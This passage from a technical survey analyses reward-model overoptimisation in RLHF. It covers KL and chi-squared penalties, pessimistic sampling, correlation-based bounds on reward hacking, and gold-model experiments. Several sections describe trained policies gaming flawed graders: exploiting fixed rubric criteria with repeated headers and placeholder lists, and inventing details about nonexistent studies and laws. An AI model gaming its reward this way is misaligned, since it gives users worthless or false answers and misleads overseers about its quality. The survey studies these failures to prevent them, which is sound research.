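| 14β | 55% |
| 16β | 90% |

With $\beta$ at 0.1, an advantage of $14\beta$ is 1.4 points, which is not a large error for a reward model whose raw scores range over several points. If scores run from 0 to 1, the advantage can reach $14\beta$ once $\beta$ falls to about 0.07. The failure rate also rises abruptly as $\beta$ falls. If a developer tests the policy when the advantage is $10\beta$ and then lowers $\beta$ by a third, the same error becomes 15 times the new $\beta$, and the failure rate rises from 2% to about 77%.

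A high score has the same effect in the formula whether it is mistaken or deserved. The formula has no term for how much data supports the score. The best available clue to that is the reference probability, but it enters only as a factor that a large enough exponential can outweigh.

### How much a small KL divergence permits

The first example ends far from the reference model, at a KL divergence of about 6.8 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural). A developer might hope to prevent it by stopping training much earlier. But suppose a policy raises the same one-in-a-million class to 1% of its responses and otherwise copies the reference model. Its KL divergence is

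$$0.01\,\log\frac{0.01}{0.000001} + 0.99\,\log\frac{0.99}{0.999999} \approx 0.092 - 0.010 = 0.082$$

The class is now 10,000 times as common, and the total KL divergence from the reference model is 0.08 nats. The coverage coefficient has risen from 1 to about 101, because the 1% of responses with a density ratio of 10,000 contribute 100 to the average.

If no two responses tie, best-of-2 sampling has a KL divergence of $\log 2 - \tfrac12$, or about 0.19 nats, more than twice that of the policy that writes a worthless response once in a hundred times. Yet best-of-2 can at most double the probability of any response, so the bad class has probability at most 2 in a million, and the coverage coefficient is only 1.33. Ranking the two policies by KL divergence would therefore make the one more likely to write a worthless response seem more cautious.

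The problem gets worse when scores are unbounded. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied reward models with heavy-tailed error, meaning that extreme errors become rare more slowly than any exponential function. They proved that some policies then reach arbitrarily high scores at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model, with no more true reward than the reference model.

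For example, suppose the chance that a reference response scores above $t$ is $1/t^2$, so that the average score is 2 and one response in $10^{12}$ scores above a million. A policy that draws one response in a thousand from that group, and otherwise copies the reference model, has a KL divergence of 0.02 nats and an average score above 1,000. If true reward lies between 0 and 1, its average can have changed by at most 0.001. With this score distribution, the sum $Z$ is infinite for every $\beta$, so the penalised objective has no maximum.

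Exponential tails remove the effect. If the chance of scoring above $t$ is $e^{-t}$, the same shift towards the top $10^{-12}$ of responses raises the average score by only about 0.03. Kwa and colleagues also show that when the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, relaxing the penalty leads to policies with arbitrarily high true reward. They adapted a discrete search method to look for reward models' extreme scores, and the tails they measured looked light.

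That is reassuring about the most dramatic failure, but it is less relevant to the one-in-a-million class, since a score that exceeds the others by $14\beta$ is bounded and therefore light-tailed. The failure there occurs because the error depends heavily on the kind of response, which the independence assumption rules out.

### A penalty that grows with the density ratio

A chi-squared divergence penalty acts on the coverage coefficient, the same quantity that appears in the error bound. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the divergence that equals $\tfrac12(C^\pi - 1)$, so penalising it amounts to penalising the coefficient.

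The reason it helps takes a few lines. Let $\hat\pi$ maximise the expected score minus $\tfrac{\beta}{2}C^{\pi}$, and compare it with any other policy $\pi^*$. Adding the penalty to the two-part regret bound from the previous section gives

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \sqrt{C^{\pi^*}\varepsilon^2} + \tfrac{\beta}{2}C^{\pi^*} + \Big[\sqrt{C^{\hat\pi}\varepsilon^2} - \tfrac{\beta}{2}C^{\hat\pi}\Big]$$

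Only the bracket depends on how far optimisation moved the policy. As $C^{\hat\pi}$ grows, the first term in the bracket grows like its square root, while the second, which is subtracted, grows in direct proportion. The bracket therefore never exceeds $\varepsilon^2/(2\beta)$, which limits the loss from overrated responses however hard the developer optimises. With $\beta = \varepsilon/\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}}$, the full bound becomes $2\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}\varepsilon^2}$, which matches the worst-case lower bound up to a constant.

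The cancellation fails if a KL penalty replaces the last term. In the 1% example, $\sqrt{C}$ is 10 while the KL divergence is 0.08, and the gap grows as the class becomes rarer.

The two penalties also produce differently shaped policies. Under a chi-squared penalty, the best density ratio is a straight line cut off at zero:

$$\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} = \max\left\{\frac{\hat r(y)-\lambda}{\beta},\,0\right\}$$

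where $\lambda$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Give the one-in-a-million class its advantage of $14\beta$ again, and its density ratio becomes 15. The policy writes it 15 times in a million, compared with 55% of the time under the KL penalty. The same $\beta$ does not mean the same overall strictness for both penalties, so the fairer comparison is how large an error it takes to reach a given failure rate. To bring the class to 1% of responses takes an advantage of $9.2\beta$ under KL and about $10{,}000\beta$ under chi-squared.

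A chi-squared penalty limits how much a policy can favor rare, excellent answers just as strictly as it does for rare answers that are wrongly scored high, because the penalty does not depend on whether the score is correct. The guarantee is only that the resulting policy is nearly as good as any policy the data cover well.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues turned the idea into a training method, χPO, by changing one line of direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, by treating $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ as the score of a response. χPO adds the density ratio $z=\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ to the logarithm, so the implied score is $\beta(z+\log z)$. It must keep the logarithm because a pure chi-squared penalty can set a response's probability to zero, and the policy then no longer determines that response's score.

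With this mixed penalty, the density ratio of the best policy is at most $1+R_{\max}/\beta$, up to a constant. Under KL alone it can reach about $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$. For a reward scale of 1 and $\beta=0.05$, the first expression is 21 and the second is about 485 million.

Their main theorem covers the whole procedure, from $n$ labelled comparisons to the finished policy. Here $\Pi$ is the set of policies that training could produce, $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure and $V_{\max}$ limits the range of the implied scores:

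$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; V_{\max}\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

The coverage coefficient of $\hat\pi$ does not appear in the bound. But the theorem requires the developer to choose $\beta$ based on $C^{\pi^*}$, which nobody knows in advance. If the developer chooses $\beta$ without using $C^{\pi^*}$, the bound grows in proportion to $C^{\pi^*}$ rather than to its square root. The factor $e^{2R_{\max}}$ comes from the Bradley-Terry model, in which a comparison between a very good answer and a very bad one almost always has the same outcome and so reveals little about the size of the difference. The theorem also assumes that the reference model in the penalty generated the labelled answers.

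One of their examples shows how badly KL can do when coverage is poor. It has a single prompt and an ordinary answer, worth 0.5, which the reference model gives half the time. Two rare answers, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, each have a probability of 1 in 20,000. All other answers are worth 0. Suppose developers collect 10,000 comparisons. There is about a 13.5% chance that neither rare answer appears, in which case developers can't tell from the data which of the two is the good one. Suppose the reward model then gets them the wrong way round.

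Always giving the ordinary answer, which the data cover well, would yield a reward of 0.5. But with $\beta$ at 0.054, the KL-optimal policy gives the worthless rare answer about half the time, so its expected reward is about 0.25 lower. A smaller $\beta$ makes this worse, and every answer in the data becomes less likely than under the reference model. Practitioners have noticed something similar with DPO, which can lower the probability of both preferred and rejected answers.

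Doubling $\beta$ to about 0.11 reduces the loss to 0.01, so a well-chosen KL penalty is adequate in this small example. A chi-squared penalty keeps the loss below 0.002 for any $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.25, so its strength is much easier to choose. Huang, Zhan and colleagues needed a more elaborate construction to show that sometimes no strength of KL penalty is adequate.

### Choosing cautiously among samples

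Developers can also apply the chi-squared penalty without training anything. In their analysis of best-of-N, Huang and colleagues proposed an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism, which samples from the chi-squared-optimal policy for one prompt at a time. It works as follows:

1. Draw N responses from the reference model and score them.
2. Sort the scores and find the threshold $\lambda$ at which the average of $\max\{(\hat r(y)-\lambda)/\beta,\,0\}$ over the N responses is exactly 1. This quantity is each response's weight.
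3. Draw N fresh responses. Go through them in order and accept each with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight that any score could produce.
4. Return the first accepted response. If the procedure accepts none, return one more ordinary sample.

The four answers in Lambert's example scored 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6. With $\beta = 0.1$, InferenceTimePessimism sets the threshold at 0.5 and gives the first two answers a weight of 0, the third a weight of 3 and the fourth a weight of 1. It therefore favours answers that score 0.8 three to one over those that score 0.6, whereas Best-of-4 would always return the answer that scored 0.8. A larger $\beta$ would make the weights more even.

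In best-of-N, a larger N both widens the search and puts more trust in the highest scores. This algorithm separates the two effects, because N sets only the amount of computation and $\beta$ limits the density ratio. In the earlier example of a 1-in-10,000 bad region, best-of-10,000 returns a response from that region 63% of the time. With $\beta$ at 0.01, the chi-squared-optimal policy does so at most about 1% of the time, and a larger N only brings the algorithm closer to that policy.

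Huang and colleagues showed that, with the right $\beta$, the algorithm reaches the square-root rate once the number of draws $N$ exceeds roughly $R_{\max}/\beta$ times a logarithmic factor. Imitating the KL-optimal policy in the same way would take about $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$ draws.

They tested the algorithm on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, using a pool of about 20,000 sampled answers per problem. With the small reward model OASST, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew, while the accuracy of InferenceTimePessimism kept rising towards a plateau. In these runs, the algorithm's two steps shared the same samples, and it fell back on best-of-N if it accepted none of them. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to single samples from the language model Phi-3-Mini, with a budget of 8,192 responses per problem.

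| Reward model | InferenceTimePessimism | Best-of-8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | +0.9% ± 0.9 | −5.6% ± 1.1 |
| GEMMA-RM (2 billion) | +5.6% ± 0.9 | +4.1% ± 1.1 |
| LLAMA-RM (3 billion) | +12.0% ± 0.9 | +12.1% ± 1.0 |
| ARMO-RM (7 billion) | +12.4% ± 0.9 | +13.1% ± 1.0 |

The comparison favours the new algorithm, because the researchers picked its best $\beta$ but fixed N for best-of-N. A developer who also tuned N could fall back to N = 1 and lose nothing. So with OASST, the algorithm avoided harm from a poor reward model, but its own gain is hard to distinguish from zero. With the two better reward models, the algorithm's caution brought no visible benefit, as the theory predicts for answers that are simply right or wrong.

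### When covering the best policy is enough

The chi-squared guarantee requires coverage only of the policy the developer hopes to match. Two papers from 2026 examine whether the same coverage is enough with a KL penalty. They include the penalty in the goal, so success means coming close to the KL-optimal policy for the true reward, which is easier than coming close to the highest possible true reward.

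*On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting with a finite number $S$ of prompts and $A$ of answers, where each data point is a noisy measurement of one answer's reward. Its algorithm averages the measurements for each answer and subtracts a margin inversely proportional to the square root of the number of measurements. An answer that never appears in the data gets the lowest score. The algorithm then puts these lowered scores into the exponential formula for the KL-optimal policy.

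Let $C_\infty$ be the largest density ratio under the true KL-optimal policy. Up to logarithms, the shortfall is then at most

$$\frac{S A\, C_\infty}{\beta n} \quad\text{with a strong penalty}, \qquad \sqrt{\frac{S A\, C_\infty}{n}} \quad\text{with a weak one}$$

and no algorithm can do better in the worst case. With a strong penalty, twice as much data halves the shortfall, whereas with a weak one it takes four times as much. As with the cautious rule of Zhu and colleagues, lowering the scores makes coverage of other policies unnecessary.

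Cautious scoring therefore gives protection that the KL penalty cannot. Ji and colleagues point out that the known guarantee without cautious scoring has an extra factor exponential in $1/\beta$, which is again about 485 million when $\beta$ is 0.05. Their own bound is also impractical for language models, because it includes the product $SA$, which counts every possible answer to every prompt.

*Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) proves that covering the best policy is also enough when the penalty is the reversed divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$. This version averages over the reference model's responses and penalizes a policy for making them unlikely. The paper's algorithm lowers scores in much the same way, which is even more necessary with this penalty because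 it limits shifts toward rare responses less. Moving half of all probability onto the one-in-a-million class produces an ordinary KL of about 6.2 nats but a reversed KL of only 0.69 nats, which would barely change if the class were a thousand times rarer. How much coverage matters here is still unsettled, because the paper's upper bound on the data required grows with the square of $C_\infty$, while its lower bound does not contain $C_\infty$.

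In real systems, the difficult part is estimating how far to lower each score. Researchers have tried to do this with ensembles and other trained forms of pessimism.

### Reward hacking as a correlation that breaks down

A developer who wants a guarantee for a particular policy needs some measure of how good the reward model is on the reference model's outputs. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses the correlation $r$ between score and true reward on the outputs of a base policy, which serves as the reference model. The paper calls a scorer a proxy only if $r$ is positive. It defines reward hacking as the case where a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

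The definition of hacking excludes scorers that were never related to the goal and improvements that are merely disappointing. One of the paper's examples is a traffic simulator that uses average speed as a proxy for short journey times, since the two go together in ordinary driving. The optimised policy permanently stops cars on the motorway's entry ramps, so traffic already on the motorway speeds up but the drivers on the ramps never arrive.

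Their theorem gives a lower limit on the gain in true reward. Measure the gains in score and in true reward in standard deviations under the base policy, and write them $\Delta\hat r$ and $\Delta r^*$. Then

$$\Delta r^* \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(\Delta\hat r - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

where $\chi^2$ is the coverage coefficient minus 1, without the factor of one half. As long as the score rises faster than the penalty term, the policy cannot be hacking.

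Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, strengthened the result by working out the worst true reward that is consistent with the correlation. For each policy they considered every reward function with correlation $r$ to the proxy, and solved for the one under which the policy does worst:

$$\Delta r^* \;\ge\; r\,\Delta\hat r - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - (\Delta\hat r)^2}$$

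To see what these formulas can certify, take best-of-N with normally distributed scores and a correlation of 0.9.

| N | Gain in score | χ² | Guaranteed gain, Laidlaw and colleagues | Guaranteed gain, Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.26 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 49.3 | −0.61 | −0.60 |

For N = 10, both bounds rule out hacking. For N = 100, neither does, even with a correlation of 0.9, which most developers would consider high. A negative number means that the true reward could fall at that correlation, not that it does.

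The weak point is the correlation $r$, which a developer has to estimate from the true rewards of a sample of base outputs. A sample provides almost no information about a class of outputs that occurs one time in a million. If such a class is overrated by seven standard deviations and the scores are otherwise perfect, the correlation is 0.99998. A typical sample would contain no outputs from that class, so the estimated correlation would be exactly 1 and the penalty term would be zero.

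Laidlaw and colleagues compared chi-squared and KL penalties on five tasks, including RLHF with a larger reward model serving as the true reward. On the RLHF task, the base policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16. At their best settings, the KL penalty reached 16.81 and the chi-squared penalty 16.94, both more than 7 points above training without a penalty. The difference between the two penalties is not convincing, because the KL results varied by 0.27 between training runs.

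Another of their comparisons matters more for AI systems that act over many steps. The usual penalty compares how likely the two policies are to take each action in a given situation. In a simulator of insulin treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy by that measure, but the patient's blood sugar drifted far out of the healthy range. Penalising changes in single actions did not improve on the base policy, while penalising the change in the whole distribution of situations and actions cut the loss by about a third. The two penalties are the same for a single reply to a single prompt.

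Liu, Sun and Zheng trained policies directly against the worst consistent reward. On the same five tasks, these policies did better in the worst case than those of Laidlaw and colleagues and remained competitive on the true reward. Estimating the density ratio well was critical. The original method trained its estimator too little, so the policy still visited situations that the base policy never reached. Training the estimator for longer was enough to remove much of the problem.

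### Penalties on responses do not restrain prompts

Everything so far concerns how the policy answers prompts. The KL penalty in RLHF is an average over a given set of prompts, and the policy does not affect which prompts users send. If the policy and the reference model face the same prompts, the prompt probabilities cancel out of the density ratio.

Suppose that one in 500,000 training prompts asks a kind of question that the reference model answers worthlessly half the time, and that the reward model rates these worthless answers highly. They make up one in a million responses to the training prompts. If 1% of users ask that kind of question after release, the worthless answers rise to 0.5% of all responses, 5,000 times their former rate. This happens even if the policy is an exact copy of the reference model, with a KL divergence of zero. A chi-squared penalty on the responses would also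 be zero.

A second problem is that the penalty is averaged over prompts, so a policy can change greatly on a few prompts and still have a low average. If training leaves the policy unchanged on 999 prompts in 1,000 and moves it 50 nats from the reference model on the last, the average KL divergence is 0.05 nats. This may be acceptable on the training prompts, but users who mostly send prompts like the last one get a policy that the penalty has hardly restrained.

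### Why errors on improbable responses may do little harm

The exponential formula describes the best policy under the penalty, which training may never reach. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) argues that wrong scores on improbable responses hardly affect training with policy-gradient algorithms, which RLHF normally uses.

These algorithms make a response more likely if its score is above the policy's current average. The difference is called the advantage. In the simplest case, where responses share no features, the logit of a response (the number that softmax turns into a probability) changes at a rate equal to the response's probability times its advantage. The logit of a one-in-a-million response therefore rises very slowly, even if the response has a huge advantage. This is partly because training rarely samples the response, but Shang and colleagues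 prove that the effect remains with exact gradients, which take every response into account.

Their result compares training on the reward model's scores with training on the true reward, where the two differ only on a set $\mathcal{Z}$ of responses. The two policies stay within a distance $\epsilon$ of each other up to training time $T$ if the initial probability of the set satisfies

$$\pi_{\theta_0}(\mathcal{Z}) \;\le\; \frac{2\,\epsilon}{\Delta_{\mathcal{Z}}\,\exp(10B^2T)}$$

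The distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities the two policies assign to any set of responses. $\Delta_{\mathcal{Z}}$ is the largest scoring error in $\mathcal{Z}$, and $B$ is the length of the longest feature vector. Time is roughly the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps.

Because the denominator contains an exponential, the permitted probability shrinks very fast as training goes on. Suppose $B=1$, the largest possible error on a scale from −1 to 1, and the distance is 0.01. The erroneous set may then have an initial probability of about 1 in 15,000 for $T=0.5$, 1 in 2.2 million for $T=1$ and 1 in 50 billion for $T=2$.

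For the one-in-a-million class, the guarantee holds only up to $T\approx0.92$, which is early in training. By then, in the same setting with unrelated features, a policy that starts with 50% on a perfect answer and 50% on a terrible one has raised the perfect answer's probability to only about 70%. The condition is sufficient but may be far stricter than necessary, so harm need not begin when it fails. Still, the theorem does not cover training that runs close to completion.

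The analysis covers only a single prompt and a policy that is linear in fixed features, trained without a KL penalty. When responses share features, a rare class of responses can become more likely indirectly. For example, if the reward model overrates flattery, training first favours the mildly flattering answers that the policy already writes. This makes stronger flattery more common, and soon the policy samples responses that had negligible probability at the start. The argument also does not help with best-of-N, which returns a top-scoring response the first time it appears.

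Shang and colleagues found mixed support for their view in experiments that trained four small language models with 13 different reward models. They tested which measure of a reward model's accuracy best predicted the improvement in a stand-in for true reward. Ignoring errors on responses that scored below the policy's average usually made the predictions better. Giving less weight to improbable responses did not do so consistently, although it should have if errors on those responses only added noise to the usual measure.

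They also proved that some reward model errors speed up training. If a mediocre answer is much more common than the best one, policy-gradient training can get stuck on it for an arbitrarily long time. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre answer a low score avoids the delay.

The argument gives good reason to doubt that a short training run will find a reward model's rarest mistakes, but it is much less reassuring about stronger optimisation. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) analyse the extreme case, an agent that knows its environment and fully maximises the score that a fixed function assigns to outcomes. They call the result catastrophic if the average true reward falls below a chosen safety threshold, set no higher than what a policy with no knowledge of the world would earn.

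The scorer provably must contain a minimum amount of information about the true reward to stay above the threshold. This minimum is inversely proportional to the chance that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. If that chance is one in a million, and the other quantities in the theorem take moderate values (a threshold of 0.5, compared with 0.01 for maximising an arbitrary objective), the scorer needs about 2.3 million bits. A comparison supplies at most one bit, and the InstructGPT data held at most about 1.2 million comparisons.

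The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so a label on one outcome gives no information about any other. Reward models are useful because this assumption is false, and a pretrained network also contains much information about what people value before it is trained on any comparisons. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of outcomes that share a reward, but they still assume that the groups are independent of one another. The theorem is therefore a weak basis for predicting how actual systems will behave, though it does show that an agent's competence can be what makes a flawed scorer dangerous.

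The same paper also proves a more hopeful result. Under a mild condition, however little information the designer can convey, some combination of scorer and KL penalty strength lets the agent do better than an uninformed policy. The proof does not identify the right strength, and in the one-in-a-million example, reducing the penalty by less than a third raised the failure rate from 2% to 55%.

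## Experiments in which a second model stands in for the true reward

The bounds in the last two sections involve a true reward that nobody observes, and paying people to judge outputs throughout an optimisation run is expensive. Most experiments on overoptimisation therefore use a gold model, usually a larger reward model, and treat its scores as the true reward. The gold model labels pairs of responses from the reference model, and researchers train a smaller reward model on those labels. They then optimise a policy against the smaller model and record both models' scores as the policy moves away from the reference model.

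Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced this design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using the prompts and models of the InstructGPT project. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters, and the reward models trained on its labels had between 3 million and 3 billion. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred, and the researchers kept 10% of the pairs for testing. They then optimised policies by best-of-N or by reinforcement learning, usually without a KL penalty. Most experiments used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters.

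One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 returned "A sponge", which the reward model scored at 0.23 and the gold model at 0.48. Best-of-100 returned an answer about a tornado, which the reward model scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. Scores on single prompts are erratic, but averages over many prompts gave smooth curves. The average gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the reward model's average score kept rising.

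### Two formulas for the rise and fall

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and set the gold score of that policy to zero. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the gold score $R$ well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ describes how fast the gain shrinks. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, and the gain is gone at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence of the peak. For reinforcement learning, the gain is gone at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

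With made-up values of 0.8 for $\alpha$ and 0.2 for $\beta$, the gold score under best-of-N peaks at a KL divergence of 4 nats, or about N = 150. It returns to zero only at 16 nats, which would take about 24 million samples per prompt. N can therefore go well past the peak before best-of-N does worse than no selection.

The formulas summarise measured curves and do not follow from a theory. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the gold score for N up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right near the start, where its slope is infinite.

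Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N, both to reach the same gold score and to overoptimise. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods, which fits the previous section's examples of policies with a small KL divergence but a large density ratio. When they plotted the gold score against the reward model's own score, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold score.

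### Data, model size and the KL penalty

Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Above that number, more data raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation. Four passes over the same comparisons gave no higher gold score than one pass, but a single pass over four times as many comparisons gave a substantially higher score.

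Larger reward models also helped. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same $\alpha$ for all reward model sizes, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the reward model grew. A larger reward model therefore mainly delayed and softened the decline. Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than the smaller one because it started from a higher gold score, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

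At a given KL divergence, a KL penalty raised the reward model's score but did not improve the best gold score available, so the gap between the two scores widened. The penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. Even if it holds generally, a penalty can help a developer who has no gold score and so can't tell when to stop training. This may explain why Laidlaw and colleagues found a KL penalty so much better than no penalty in the RLHF experiment described earlier.

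The same rise and fall appears when there is no separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods that learn directly from comparisons. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset, and the win rate was how often it preferred the model's. Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, and runs with weak penalties often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, but so did a quadratic in $d$.

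Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the comparisons covering only a tiny share of possible responses. Suppose answer A is labelled better than answer B in one comparison and worse in another. DPO's loss depends only on the relative probability of A and B, so a policy that splits all its probability between them fits these labels no better than one that almost always writes a third, unlabelled answer. In a small artificial task, all three methods moved probability onto sequences absent from the data.

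### How much more data can buy

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proposed one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. Their theory starts with a stock of possible responses whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each prompt makes a random fraction $p$ of the stock suitable as answers. A developer has labels for $M$ pairs, chosen without knowledge of the rewards or of the prompt, and a KL budget of $K$. However cleverly the developer uses the labels, the average gain in true reward over the reference model is at most

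$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The limit from the KL budget follows from a standard inequality. The average of any quantity under the new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of the quantity's exponential under the reference model. Applying this to the reward gain multiplied by a positive number $t$ limits the gain to $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$. This bound is smallest when $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

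The limit from the data follows from the number of labelled responses. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit a given prompt. Because the rewards are independent, the labels give no information about any other response, whose expected reward stays at the average. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best labelled response, and the expected maximum of $m$ normal draws is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the average.

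Aouad and colleagues also show how to come close to this limit. A developer can compare every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, which ranks them completely. For large budgets, choosing by that ranking gets within a factor of $\sqrt2$ of the limit. In practice, the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller budget wastes information, and a larger one adds risk without raising the limit.

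| Comparisons | Largest gain, full overlap (p = 1) | KL budget needed for it | Largest gain, 1% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 4.17σ | 8.7 nats | 2.87σ |
| 30,000 | 4.69σ | 11.0 nats | 3.58σ |
| 300,000 | 5.16σ | 13.3 nats | 4.17σ |

A hundred times as much data increases the gain by about 24% when prompts overlap fully and by about 45% when they overlap by 1%. The increase is larger with 1% overlap because the first few thousand comparisons then contain few responses that suit any given prompt.

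To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The reference model generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, or 300 pairs per prompt. They increased the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons by adding prompts. They tested the reward models on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, and recorded the gold score at the N where it was highest.

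For the smallest reward model, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score across ten data sizes. A line in $\sqrt{M}$ explained 80.3%, and a line in $M$ explained 57.1%. The law also fitted well when the researchers reweighted the sampled responses to imitate the KL-optimal policy, and when they added noise that flipped about a third of the labels.

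Returns to data diminish very quickly, but the exact formula is less certain. A line in $\log M$ explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest model, and with noisy labels it fitted that model slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ did. The two formulas are hard to tell apart because $\log M$ only doubles as $M$, the number of comparisons, rises from 600 to 300,000. For the two larger reward models, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted significantly better.

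The theory's assumptions also match the experiment poorly. The theory assumes that reward models learn nothing about unlabelled responses, yet none of the test prompts had any labelled responses. All the measured gain therefore came from generalisation, which the theory represents only through the overlap $p$. With full overlap, the bound would stop rising at about 1,500 comparisons, because best-of-8,192 has a KL divergence of only 8 nats. The measured gains kept growing far beyond that point, so either the effective overlap is small or the reward models were well below the bound. The fit is good evidence that gains grow slowly, but weak evidence for the theory's explanation of why.

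Two features of the design make the experiment less useful to developers. The researchers kept the number of comparisons per prompt fixed, so the experiment measures the value of covering more prompts but not of collecting more responses to each one. They also chose N using the gold score, which developers don't have.

### Does the gold score fall or level off?

Some of the clearest recent evidence that the second model's score can fall during training comes from work with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a grader checks one by one. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-4o mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, they tested the policy on a separate medical benchmark, where both GPT-4o mini and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked the answers. Both scores rose at first, but Claude's peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and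 then declined, while GPT-4o mini's climbed to 72%. In a second run, on science questions, the stronger model's score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

The grader's mistakes were almost all in the policy's favour. It rejected at most 3.1% of the criteria that the stronger model accepted, but credited many that the stronger model rejected. Late in training, the answers were largely repeated headers and placeholder lists. Rewarding a random subset of the criteria at each step reduced the decline, which suggests that the policy had been exploiting criteria that never changed. GPT-4o mini had not learned from labelled outputs of the reference model, so these results are stronger evidence of overoptimisation in general than of the limits of a particular training set.

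Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, found that the gold score leveled off instead. They averaged two gold models and trained small Qwen and Llama policies with a mild KL penalty. By the end of training, 41% to 66% of the gain in the reward model's score had no matching gain in the gold score, but the gold score was at most 0.1 standard deviations below its peak. They attribute the plateau to the penalty. The gold score declined more in a run with a looser penalty than in runs with stricter ones, but the differences were small.

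Two of their reward models also show how little can be inferred from accuracy on familiar data. One was built on Qwen and the other on Llama, but both learned from the same pool of labelled pairs and ranked 79.8% of held-out pairs correctly. When asked about studies, laws and towns that do not exist, policies trained against the Qwen reward model invented details in 97% to 100% of cases. Policies trained against the Llama one did so in only 17% to 30%, but they also left most ordinary factual questions unanswered. The training prompts rarely included unanswerable questions, so the labels gave little information about how a reward model should score responses to them.

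In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found that a more accurate grader can be worse to train against. They compared graders that write out their reasoning before choosing between two stories with graders that answer at once. The reasoning graders agreed with the gold model more often on stories written by people, but in seven of eight matched settings, policies trained against the graders that answered at once reached a higher peak gold score. One reasoning grader also trained a better policy when its accuracy was 79.2% than it did later, at 82.3%. The two kinds of grader differed in training method as well as format, so the experiment does not show that reasoning caused the difference.

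### Using a reward model to train a fresh policy

In simulated control tasks, researchers can write down the true reward, so they need no gold model. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, used such tasks to test whether a learned reward model can train a new policy. They first trained a policy and a reward model together, using labelled comparisons of that policy's behaviour. They then froze the reward model and used it to train a second policy from random weights.

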